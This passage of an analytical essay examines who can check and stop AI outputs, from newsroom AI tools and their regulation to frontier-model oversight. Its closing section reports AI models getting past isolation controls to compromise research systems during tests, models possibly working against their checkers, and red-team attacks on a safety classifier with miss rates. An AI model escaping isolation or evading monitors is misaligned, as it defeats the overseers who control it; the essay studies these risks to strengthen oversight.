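| Adopting the tool | Domain editor | Senior editor, advised by ethics staff | Technologists |
| Setting its threshold | Domain editor | Ethics staff and domain editors | Technologists |
| Approving an item | Reporter or domain editor | Reporter or domain editor | Often nobody |
| Withdrawing the tool | Domain editor | Senior editor, advised by ethics staff | Technologists |
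| Issuing a correction | Domain editor | Domain editor | Domain editor |

At a small newspaper like Fjell-Ljom, one or two editors can hold all five powers. The BBC is closer to the second arrangement, with accountable senior editors and central advisers. The third arrangement can arise when a publisher treats an AI feature as part of its app instead of as journalism.

Some of these powers affect far more items than others. A Bloomberg journalist who removes a faulty summary has stopped one error, but the tool goes on producing summaries. In the example newsroom, withdrawing the tool would prevent all four errors that reach readers each day, but it would also remove 180 sound items. Setting the cut-off for which items are checked can matter just as much. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, counts the people who build a system and set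 its cut-offs among those who influence its decisions, even if no one watches it run. A technologist who raises a cut-off from 0.25% to 2.5% may keep thousands of items from checkers without reading any of them.

The domain editor is usually responsible for corrections in all three arrangements. So when a product team runs the tool, the editor may have to answer to readers for errors without having had any of the other four powers.

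### The Washington Post's AI podcasts

In December 2025, The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast" in its mobile app. Users chose the topics, length and AI hosts, and the tool turned the paper's journalism into a personal audio briefing. Tani (2025) reports in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that within 48 hours, staff had found mispronunciations, invented quotes and quotes credited to the wrong person. The tool also inserted commentary, for instance by presenting a source's opinion as the paper's position.

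The company already knew the scripts had problems. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, describes an internal review of three rounds of testing, in which between 68% and 84% of scripts failed. Testers judged whether each script was publishable and had instructions to fail it if in doubt. The review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much and could introduce new risks. The product review team nevertheless recommended release, proposing to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom and to label the tool as a work in progress that could make errors.

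The failure rates probably overstate how many scripts had serious errors, because the testers were trying to list as many problems as they could. But even if half the failures in the best round were only doubtful cases, 34% of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish. The tests had a standard for each script but, as far as is known, no pass rate that the tool had to reach before launch. If the Post had agreed on one beforehand, say 95%, the product team would have needed someone's permission to ignore it.

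Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, told colleagues that the errors had been "frustrating for all of us". Another editor found it "truly astonishing" that the launch had gone ahead, and wrote, "If we were serious we would pull this tool immediately." The tool was still available when Tani's second article appeared on December 14. The chief technology officer and the head of product had announced the podcasts to staff, but Tani doesn't report who made the final decision to launch or whether Pensiero could have blocked it.

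The Post defended the product as a beta, a version released for testing. A spokesperson said that digital products go through design, development and a beta stage, and launch fully only if customers like them. Some product staff saw the errors as a normal part of testing. A senior product figure at a rival news organisation said that users often ask for personalisation.

The Post didn't need a public test to learn that the scripts contained errors. A public test can reveal things that an internal one can't, such as whether anyone wants to listen, but the Post could have measured interest with a small group of volunteers. The label is also a weak safeguard. Someone who tries unfinished software accepts that it may crash, but a politician hasn't agreed to the risk that the tool will attribute an invented quote to them. Listeners may be driving or cooking, and few will stop to compare a quote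 with the original article.

Personalisation also makes the usual safeguard, having a person approve each script, impractical. At four minutes a script, a checker with 300 productive minutes a day could read 75 scripts, so a few hundred listeners with different briefings would require several checkers. If nobody can approve each script, the decisions to adopt and withdraw the tool matter much more. At the Post, the product side at least recommended adopting it. Corrections are also harder, because the paper would have to find out which listeners had heard a particular error.

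Nobody seems to have reported publicly whether later scripts were better, or whether the newsroom gained a veto over such launches. The episode is good evidence that editors can see a problem but be unable to act on it quickly. It is not good evidence that the podcasts stayed as bad as they were in testing.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to a failing machine can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it instead. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of Elish's cases, official accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although an indicator light had led them to believe that an open valve was closed.

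A checker can end up in the same position. When the example newsroom doubled its output without hiring anyone, published errors rose from 4 a day to 16. Eight of those would have reached readers even if the checkers had still caught 80% of mistakes, because there were twice as many mistakes to catch. The other eight got through because checkers had 2.25 minutes per item instead of four. The manager's decision added 12 errors a day, but an approval log would show a checker's name beside all 16.

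Blaming the checker is sometimes fair. The lawyer who signed the filing in Mata v. Avianca without looking up the cases could have looked them up or refused to sign. It is less clear whether blaming the checker would be fair in Cleveland. Reporters there have the final say over the AI drafts that carry their bylines, but those who must file four stories a day may not have time to use that power, and nothing suggests that they can refuse to work with the desk.

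Whether a checker deserves the blame depends on the source material, the time available and what happens to checkers who reject items. If checkers must explain every rejection to an annoyed manager but don't have to explain approvals, the organisation has made approval the easy choice. A newsroom could reduce this imbalance by counting late or dropped items against the tool's record instead of the checker's.

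A related problem is that ethics staff may be responsible for good conduct without being able to require it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development at technology companies. It reports that launches took priority, that ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics companies used to judge success, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on. Workers who raised concerns often put their careers at some risk. Interviews at technology companies can't show how common the problem is in newsrooms, but the Post's standards editor does seem to have been in a similar position, at least in the first days after launch.

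Giving ethics staff a veto would let them stop a harmful tool, but if they were blamed for harmful tools and got no credit for useful ones, they would have good reason to reject both. Laux prefers to design oversight on the assumption that the overseers themselves may fail, and proposes six principles taken from democratic government, including justification, periodical mandates and collective decisions. Laux meant them mainly for public institutions, but a newsroom could adapt them. A standards editor could have the power to suspend any tool alone for 48 hours, after which a senior editor and a senior technologist would have to decide together, in writing, whether to restore it. Permission to use a tool could also expire after six months unless new test results justified renewing it. These rules would limit the loss from a mistaken suspension to two days of output and keep a mistaken approval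 from lasting indefinitely.

### What the European Union requires

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced or changed it. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, with a transition until December 2 for AI systems that were already on the market. Publishers are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. (The Act makes a separate exception for uses that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crime.)

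To help organisations comply, independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026. Joining is voluntary, and the European Commission says that the code adds no duties to those in the Act. Commitment 4 of its section on labelling explains how a signatory can rely on the exemption:

- Media service providers that are already subject to editorial standards and media regulation can apply their existing review procedures.
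- Other signatories need a policy for review before publication. It must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and measures that ensure adequate review. They must also publish contact details for the responsible person or function.

Signatories do not have to document the review of each text, and the drafters had reasons not to require it. Records of every edit could expose confidential sources, and the code states that the commitment must not affect media freedom or editorial independence. Proving that someone had read every AI headline would also be a heavy burden for a small publisher.

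An organisation could have a policy that names an editor and describes a two-step review, yet its checkers could still approve summaries without opening the articles. The code calls for adequate review but sets no minimum time, detection rate or test. It encourages signatories to let outsiders report missing or incorrect labels, but outsiders usually can't tell from an unlabelled text how carefully anyone checked it.

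European data-protection law has faced the same difficulty. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Laux explains that if nominal human involvement were enough to avoid the restriction, companies could have someone rubber-stamp the decisions. Data-protection regulators responded that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The draft of the AI Act that Laux analysed went further for high-risk systems, requiring overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 50(4) contains no such requirement for someone who checks a news summary.

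A regulator could still use the description of staff to work out how much time each check gets. If a website publishes 2,000 AI items a day and lists one checker with 300 productive minutes, that person has nine seconds for each item. The regulator would not need a log of individual reviews to doubt that these checks were adequate. But the calculation exposes only extreme cases, and it is less useful for media companies, which can rely on procedures they already have.

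The Act and the code also differ slightly in wording. To avoid the label under the Act, a publisher needs both a review (or editorial control) and someone with editorial responsibility. The code defines the text that needs a label as text that has had no review and for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Read literally, that definition excludes text that nobody checked but for which a publisher accepts responsibility. This would describe AI search summaries like those The New York Times has been testing. The Act should take precedence, because the code doesn't replace it. A publisher that accepts responsibility for unchecked summaries on public affairs would still need to label them in the EU, unless it could argue that its general editorial control over the tool was enough.

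### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's legislature considered a much stricter rule. As introduced by Senator Patricia Fahy in July 2025, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) required a human worker to review any news content that AI had created in whole or in material part. The worker needed the authority to "approve, deny, or modify" it. The bill also required employers to tell their staff how they used AI, and barred them from using it to replace workers or cut their hours. Newsrooms would have had to label substantially AI-generated content as well as review it, whereas in the EU a review can replace the label.

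Lawmakers removed the review requirement and the job protections when they first amended the bill, and added penalties in the final version. The bill that passed in June 2026 requires only labels. News content that was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI must carry a conspicuous notice at the top, or a spoken one at the start of audio. The attorney general could ask a court to stop violations and impose a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The Senate passed the bill 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

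One labeling exemption could reward rewriting more than checking. Content that is eligible for copyright registration needs no label, and in the United States AI-assisted work is eligible only if it contains enough human authorship. A checker who compares every sentence of an AI summary with the article and approves it unchanged has probably added no authorship, so the summary needs a label. If a colleague instead rewrites the summary in livelier prose without checking the facts, that may add enough authorship to avoid the label.

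Supporters see the bill as a way to make newsrooms keep their promises. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA union, says in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) that publishers can ignore or change their own AI guidelines at will. The Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026) presents disclosure as a way to restore public trust, and the president of The NewsGuild of New York (2026) called the bill "an important first step". Schleuss is right that internal guidelines are hard to enforce, but the final bill would enforce only disclosure, so a publisher could comply by labelling its AI stories without ever checking them.

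Opponents include publishers, broadcasters and free-speech groups. The New York State Broadcasters Association objects that a station could be liable for an accurate story because of the tool that produced it, or for a national report that used AI without the station's knowledge. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the label would force news organisations to take a position on a public controversy. Rottman also fears that officials could use injunctions to censor the press for political reasons. The text allows a court to restrain further violations, so a publisher could presumably comply by adding the label instead of withdrawing the story. But the attorney general could also issue subpoenas to find out how a newsroom produced an article, and a hostile official might value that power more than the fines.

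Another objection is that the bill doesn't define "substantially". The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that editors would have to guess whether AI transcription, translation or summarising counts as substantial, and then decide a question of copyright law for each item. The institute expects cautious publishers to label everything or give up AI, and small newsrooms to suffer most because they can't afford the legal advice. The objection is strong for mixed work such as the Cleveland drafts, but weaker for a page of AI summaries that nobody rewrites, which most editors could recognise as AI-generated without a lawyer.

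Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026 to sign or veto the bill, which would take effect 60 days after becoming law. The bill was one of 388 still awaiting a decision on November 4, according to *WITH ELECTION IN REAR VIEW MIRROR, GOVERNOR HOCHUL MUST DECIDE THE FATE* (2026), in which the campaign group NYPIRG urged her to approve it. She appears not to have decided by early December.

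In November, Hochul vetoed a bill separate from the FAIR News Act, in a batch of 61 decisions that Clark (2026) describes in *Full list*. That bill would have required generative AI systems to warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Hochul objected that it applied to all such systems regardless of context, including artistic and expressive content, and might violate free-speech protections, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. The FAIR News Act is narrower because it covers only news media, although it defines news media to include entertainment programming. But courts protect editorial speech more strongly than advertising, where Hochul has already signed a law requiring labels on AI-generated performers. The veto is therefore somewhat encouraging for opponents of the FAIR News Act, but it doesn't settle what Hochul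 will do.

### The arbitration at Politico

Journalists at Politico already had enforceable rules on AI in their union contract. The company had to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would significantly affect their work, and to ensure human oversight when it used AI for newsgathering. In 2024, Politico published live AI summaries of the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. In 2025, it began offering paying subscribers a tool that generated policy reports from its journalism. The union took both cases to arbitration.

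In November 2025, the arbitrator ruled for the union, finding that Politico had broken the contract's terms on notice and human oversight. The arbitrator also counted summarising a live event for publication as newsgathering, even when software does it. Politico had argued that newsroom standards did not apply to the subscriber tool because people outside the newsroom had built it. If the arbitrator had accepted this, a publisher could have avoided its promises about AI by giving the work to a product team.

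A contract like this gives journalists some influence over how a tool is adopted, which those at the Post lacked. They can learn about a launch two months ahead and object while it is still easy to change. Contracts also avoid the main constitutional objection to the FAIR News Act, since the publisher has agreed to the terms and no state official enforces them. Rottman, who opposes the bill, would prefer policies that protect this kind of bargaining, and Schleuss, who supports it, also plans to keep negotiating over AI.

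However, arbitration is too slow to stop publication in an emergency. The ruling came about 15 months after the first live summaries, too late to keep any of their errors from readers. Arbitration also helps only newsrooms with a union that is strong enough to win such terms and can pay to enforce them. A contract that let a named editor suspend a tool during the dispute would protect readers sooner and give that editor power to match the responsibility for corrections.

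## What carries over to checking the outputs of frontier models

Besides summarising news, frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, answer questions on almost any subject, run commands on people's computers and prove theorems. A check before publication works best when the checker knows the material, reviewers can keep up with the volume, separate checks miss different errors, and someone can stop the release. A newsroom that summarises its own articles can meet all four conditions, but people who check the outputs of frontier models often can't, and which condition fails depends on the kind of output.

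### Checking without the original article

A reporter can compare a summary with the article, but someone who checks a chatbot's answer usually has to find a source first. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how well people do this with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. People recruited online, but not selected for skill at fact-checking, judged whether each sentence was accurate. They could search the web.

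Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of several raters 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

People still improved the result where the AI was unsure. The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Confidence was 62% or lower for 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The AI was correct on 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for the people's majority vote. Using people's verdicts for the 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences.

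They then gave different groups of raters different kinds of help from the AI. The table shows how often individual raters judged the low-confidence sentences correctly.

| What the AI showed raters | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
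| Verdict and confidence score | Significantly better than with no help | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

The AI's reasoning made its wrong verdicts more persuasive, a form of automation bias. Raters followed the AI too readily despite several on-screen warnings that it could be wrong. Showing raters only quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. With evidence, the raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

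With five or six people rating each sentence, at about 15 ratings an hour, the 280 sentences would take roughly 100 hours of work. People and the AI together produced about 69 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, so each additional correct verdict took about an hour and a half.

The benefit of help also faded in a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time without help. Seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the earlier gain from evidence, because people who had already rated sentences could take part in the experiment that reached 91.3%.

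The study supports showing a verification desk's checkers the source passage and withholding the AI's opinion of it. The desk should also retest any such aid once its checkers are experienced.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on harder material. The 3,957 items included plans by AI agents that might be unsafe and conversations in which a model might have lied. Three people voted on each item. In one version, an AI offered the voters up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, it split the task into parts and usually filled in most of them.

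People's overall accuracy changed little with AI help, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first version and 64.5% with the second. But on items that the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from about 36% to between 20% and 22%. They recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two versions. These comparisons were observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop. The results are still a good reason to measure how often checkers correct the AI's mistakes, because overall accuracy can hold steady while that rate falls.

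### When experts disagree about the right answer

Some outputs can't be checked against any source. *TASTE*, which Baig, Joren and Benton published on Anthropic's alignment research blog in August 2026, tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. The model has to choose the proposal that experts labelled as better in each of 92 pairs. The best model in the original test matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

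With so few pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The 77% matters more to anyone who organises checking, because even people who know the field would disagree with the label on nearly one pair in four. A desk that tested its checkers on such proposals would struggle to tell a poor checker from a good one who reasonably disagreed with the label.

Checking a summary is easier in this respect, since almost everyone agrees that an invented quote is wrong. But judging whether a summary has chosen the right main point is more like the problem in TASTE. Even if two checkers discussed every disagreement, the newsroom couldn't calculate a detection rate, because it would still have no certain answer to compare their judgments with.

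### Approving every step of a coding agent

When coding agents, which write software and run commands for a user, ask for approval too often, people approve almost everything. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before many actions by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

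A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably safe. Users may also reject a plan that contains no mistake because they want something different. To measure how well people detect dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

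Testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Early in a session they stopped about 17%, but after 50 or more requests they stopped about 5%. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well regardless of session length.

This is the closest available evidence on how newsroom checkers might perform over a shift, but it may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can run with fewer interruptions, and it doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the study.

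Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky tasks.

Too many requests can also lead people to abandon the check. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

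Experienced users tend to approve fewer of an agent's steps in advance but interrupt it somewhat more often when they see something wrong. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. In Anthropic's data, that share rose to more than 40% after about 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

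Interrupting works for an agent whose user can watch it and undo a mistake. A newsroom can't undo the effect of a false report of a conviction on people who have already read it, so it shouldn't replace checks before publication with a promise to intervene. It could still borrow the idea of approving the plan by having an editor approve the main points and sources of a long AI-written explainer before the tool drafts it. A checker could then compare the draft with what the editor approved.

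Anthropic now lets the classifier review most actions, with a return to manual approval after it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is like a newsroom that lets software screen routine items but sends every court story to an editor.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

In one day in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. This was far more expert work than a group of experts could have checked in advance. Each result took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT's Pro tier, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

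If one mathematician checked one manuscript a week, checking all 722 would take about 15 years, and some papers would take much longer than a week. OpenAI's announcement describes three safeguards: proofs that a computer can check, a procedure for revising papers, and advice on how to release the results from an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study. It doesn't describe a person reviewing every paper. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that OpenAI warned readers that results without computer-checkable proofs might contain errors.

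A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI also corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours. Together, the 17 papers are 2.4% of the release. That figure includes only what people found in a day, so it is not the full error rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also notes that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

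The withdrawals show that a mathematical result can fail because of an error in another paper, whereas an error in one news summary usually does not affect the next. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof in the release that depends on two other new papers. When time is limited, reviewers should therefore start with the papers that many others rely on, even if those are no more likely than the rest to contain a mistake.

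Estimates of the share of results that came with computer-checkable proofs differ slightly. Leech and colleagues put it at 42% on October 10, and the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, put it at about 45% in November. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted such proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. This figure is probably lower because several manuscripts can belong to one result, since 162 is about 44% of the 372 results. OpenAI has also said that it would add more proofs as it obtained them.

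### What a proof checker settles

The computer-checkable proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI model first writes the theorem as a formal statement, then writes a proof, which Lean accepts only if every step follows fixed rules. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement is true, no matter who wrote the proof or how long it is. Lean would have rejected a step that depended on a wrong sign.

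Lean can't determine whether the formal statement matches what the paper claims in English. For example, in Lean's arithmetic for natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because these numbers can't be negative. If someone uses them in a theorem that was meant to involve ordinary subtraction, the proof may be valid but establish a different theorem. A theorem can also be trivially true by accident, and Lean will still accept its proof. This happens when the theorem covers all objects with a certain set of properties, but no object has them all.

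Someone who understands the subject therefore has to check that the formal statement, including its definitions, matches the intended one. This can be much quicker than reading the proof. One of OpenAI's papers uses 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. Leech and colleagues report that the result's formal statement is nine lines long and takes its definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mismatch. A less familiar subject may need many new definitions, which a reviewer would also have to read.

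A valid proof also doesn't show that a paper credits earlier work properly or explains its ideas clearly. In August, some mathematicians accused OpenAI of failing to meet academic standards in an earlier set of results. OpenAI told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026) that it planned small updates to the paper and took responsibility for the results' correctness, but that responsibility doesn't answer a complaint about credit. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the October release called it "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

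News organisations can only partly use this division of work. Software can check that a quote appears word for word in a transcript, as Lean can check that a proof step is valid. An editor still has to decide whether the transcript is the right source and whether the quote fairly represents what the speaker meant. Software cannot prove that a summary has kept every important qualification, because nobody has a formal definition of "important".

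### Whether people and models miss the same errors

Human checks are most useful when people catch what the software misses. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies. This fits the overlap researchers have found between AI reviewers, and is a reason to include people even when they are no more accurate than the software.

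On 12.7% of the items, unassisted people were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong. Always knowing which to trust would raise accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but nobody knows in advance which is right. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and raters. On average, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse than using only the source that was more accurate overall.

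An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found less room for people to improve on AI. People were right and AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, and combining their judgements improved on AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. The gain was larger in the Google DeepMind study because its AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether the AI was right.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that tired or inattentive people may add even less. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 it missed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Together, the two checks would stop 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the 89.0% the classifier stopped alone.

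The six extra catches could still matter if any of those commands would have caused serious damage. But the testers reviewed 1,053 commands to find them, in addition to all the ordinary requests. Asking people to look closely at a few plans or high-risk actions would probably be a better use of their time.

### Who can stop a frontier model

No organisation could have staff approve every answer from a popular chatbot. Suppose 500 million people each receive one answer a week, which is fewer than most receive, and each check takes one minute. The checks would take more than 8 million hours a week, or about 333,000 checkers with 25 productive hours each. Developers therefore decide whether to release the model as a whole, and leave most individual answers to automated safeguards.

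The decision to release a frontier model is similar to a newsroom's decision to adopt a tool. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines levels of dangerous capability and requires safeguards for models that reach them. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

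OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which meant that it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had defined this level before the model reached it, but The Washington Post apparently had not defined a comparable level in advance for its AI podcasts.

In November, OpenAI described a series of reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass one before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release. Each review gives someone a chance to stop the model before more people can use it. During research, training takes place without internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

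The 35-second figure applies to research jobs, so it doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a model that customers already use. Even a fast shutdown helps only if someone notices the problem and has permission to act.

OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally these would be safety cases, which set out evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as an aspiration and acknowledges that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

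A written case could make a weak decision easier to challenge, because reviewers would have to explain why the evidence was good enough. But under the 2025 framework, the leaders who can reject safety advice also run the company that benefits from a release. A similar conflict arises when an editor reports to the executive who launched a tool. In both cases, the review is stronger if someone with no stake in the outcome can delay the decision.

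### The flagged account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI also uses thresholds to decide when a person should examine a user's conversations and when to contact the police. These decisions involve the same sequence of an automated flag, a human check and a referral to someone with more authority, although they do not concern publication.

In June 2025, reviewers examined a ChatGPT account that an automated system had flagged. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, the account's owner became the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police alleged the 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25, then took her own life.

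O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rule required for a referral to the police. OpenAI had since made the rule more flexible, so a conversation could justify a referral even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts would also help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under the new rule.

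The automated flag had worked, and the case had reached people who could act. A more sensitive detector or more checkers would not have changed the outcome unless they had also produced new evidence. The decision depended on the standard for making a referral, so changing that standard addressed the problem more directly. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting.

A lower threshold may also expose private conversations to the police and lead officers to people who never intended violence. The formula that compares the harm from an error with the cost of a check would have to include these harms. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI gave no baseline for the figure. Outsiders can't judge whether the new threshold is right without knowing how many accounts reviewers examined or how many referrals the police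 found useful.

OpenAI can also change the rule again. As of April 2026, no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats they found on their platforms, according to The Next Web (2026).

### Where the comparison breaks down

A frontier model that can use tools may cause harm before release, whereas a draft news summary can't harm readers while it waits for approval unless someone leaks it. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and those of another company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A review just before release would have been too late to prevent this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly covers some internal uses as well as released models.

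Another difference is that a model might work against its checker. The newsroom formulas assume that mistakes don't depend on who is looking for them. If a model's faults depend on how people check it, checkers could catch a far smaller share of them than of seeded errors. Adding checkers who all use the same method might not help much.

Testing against deliberate attacks is more relevant here than seeding ordinary mistakes. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI safety, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks placed in records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of these attacks secret from Anthropic, so the improvement was not limited to examples Anthropic had seen. Because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses, the 7% doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails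 in normal use. The test also can't rule out kinds of attack that the testers didn't think of.

Jain and colleagues argue that possible sabotage is a reason not to trust AI raters fully and to keep people involved in oversight. They acknowledge that people can sabotage a system too, but say organisations have much more experience guarding against that. The experiment with dangerous commands suggests that simply giving people more items to approve would be a poor way to involve them.

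In the closest newsroom parallel, the Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a fake columnist because of an invoice, not the writing. Developers can likewise limit what a model can access and independently monitor what it does without relying on a checker to spot deception in its answers. OpenAI's tests show that access limits can also fail, so developers need to test them as carefully as the checks on a model's output.
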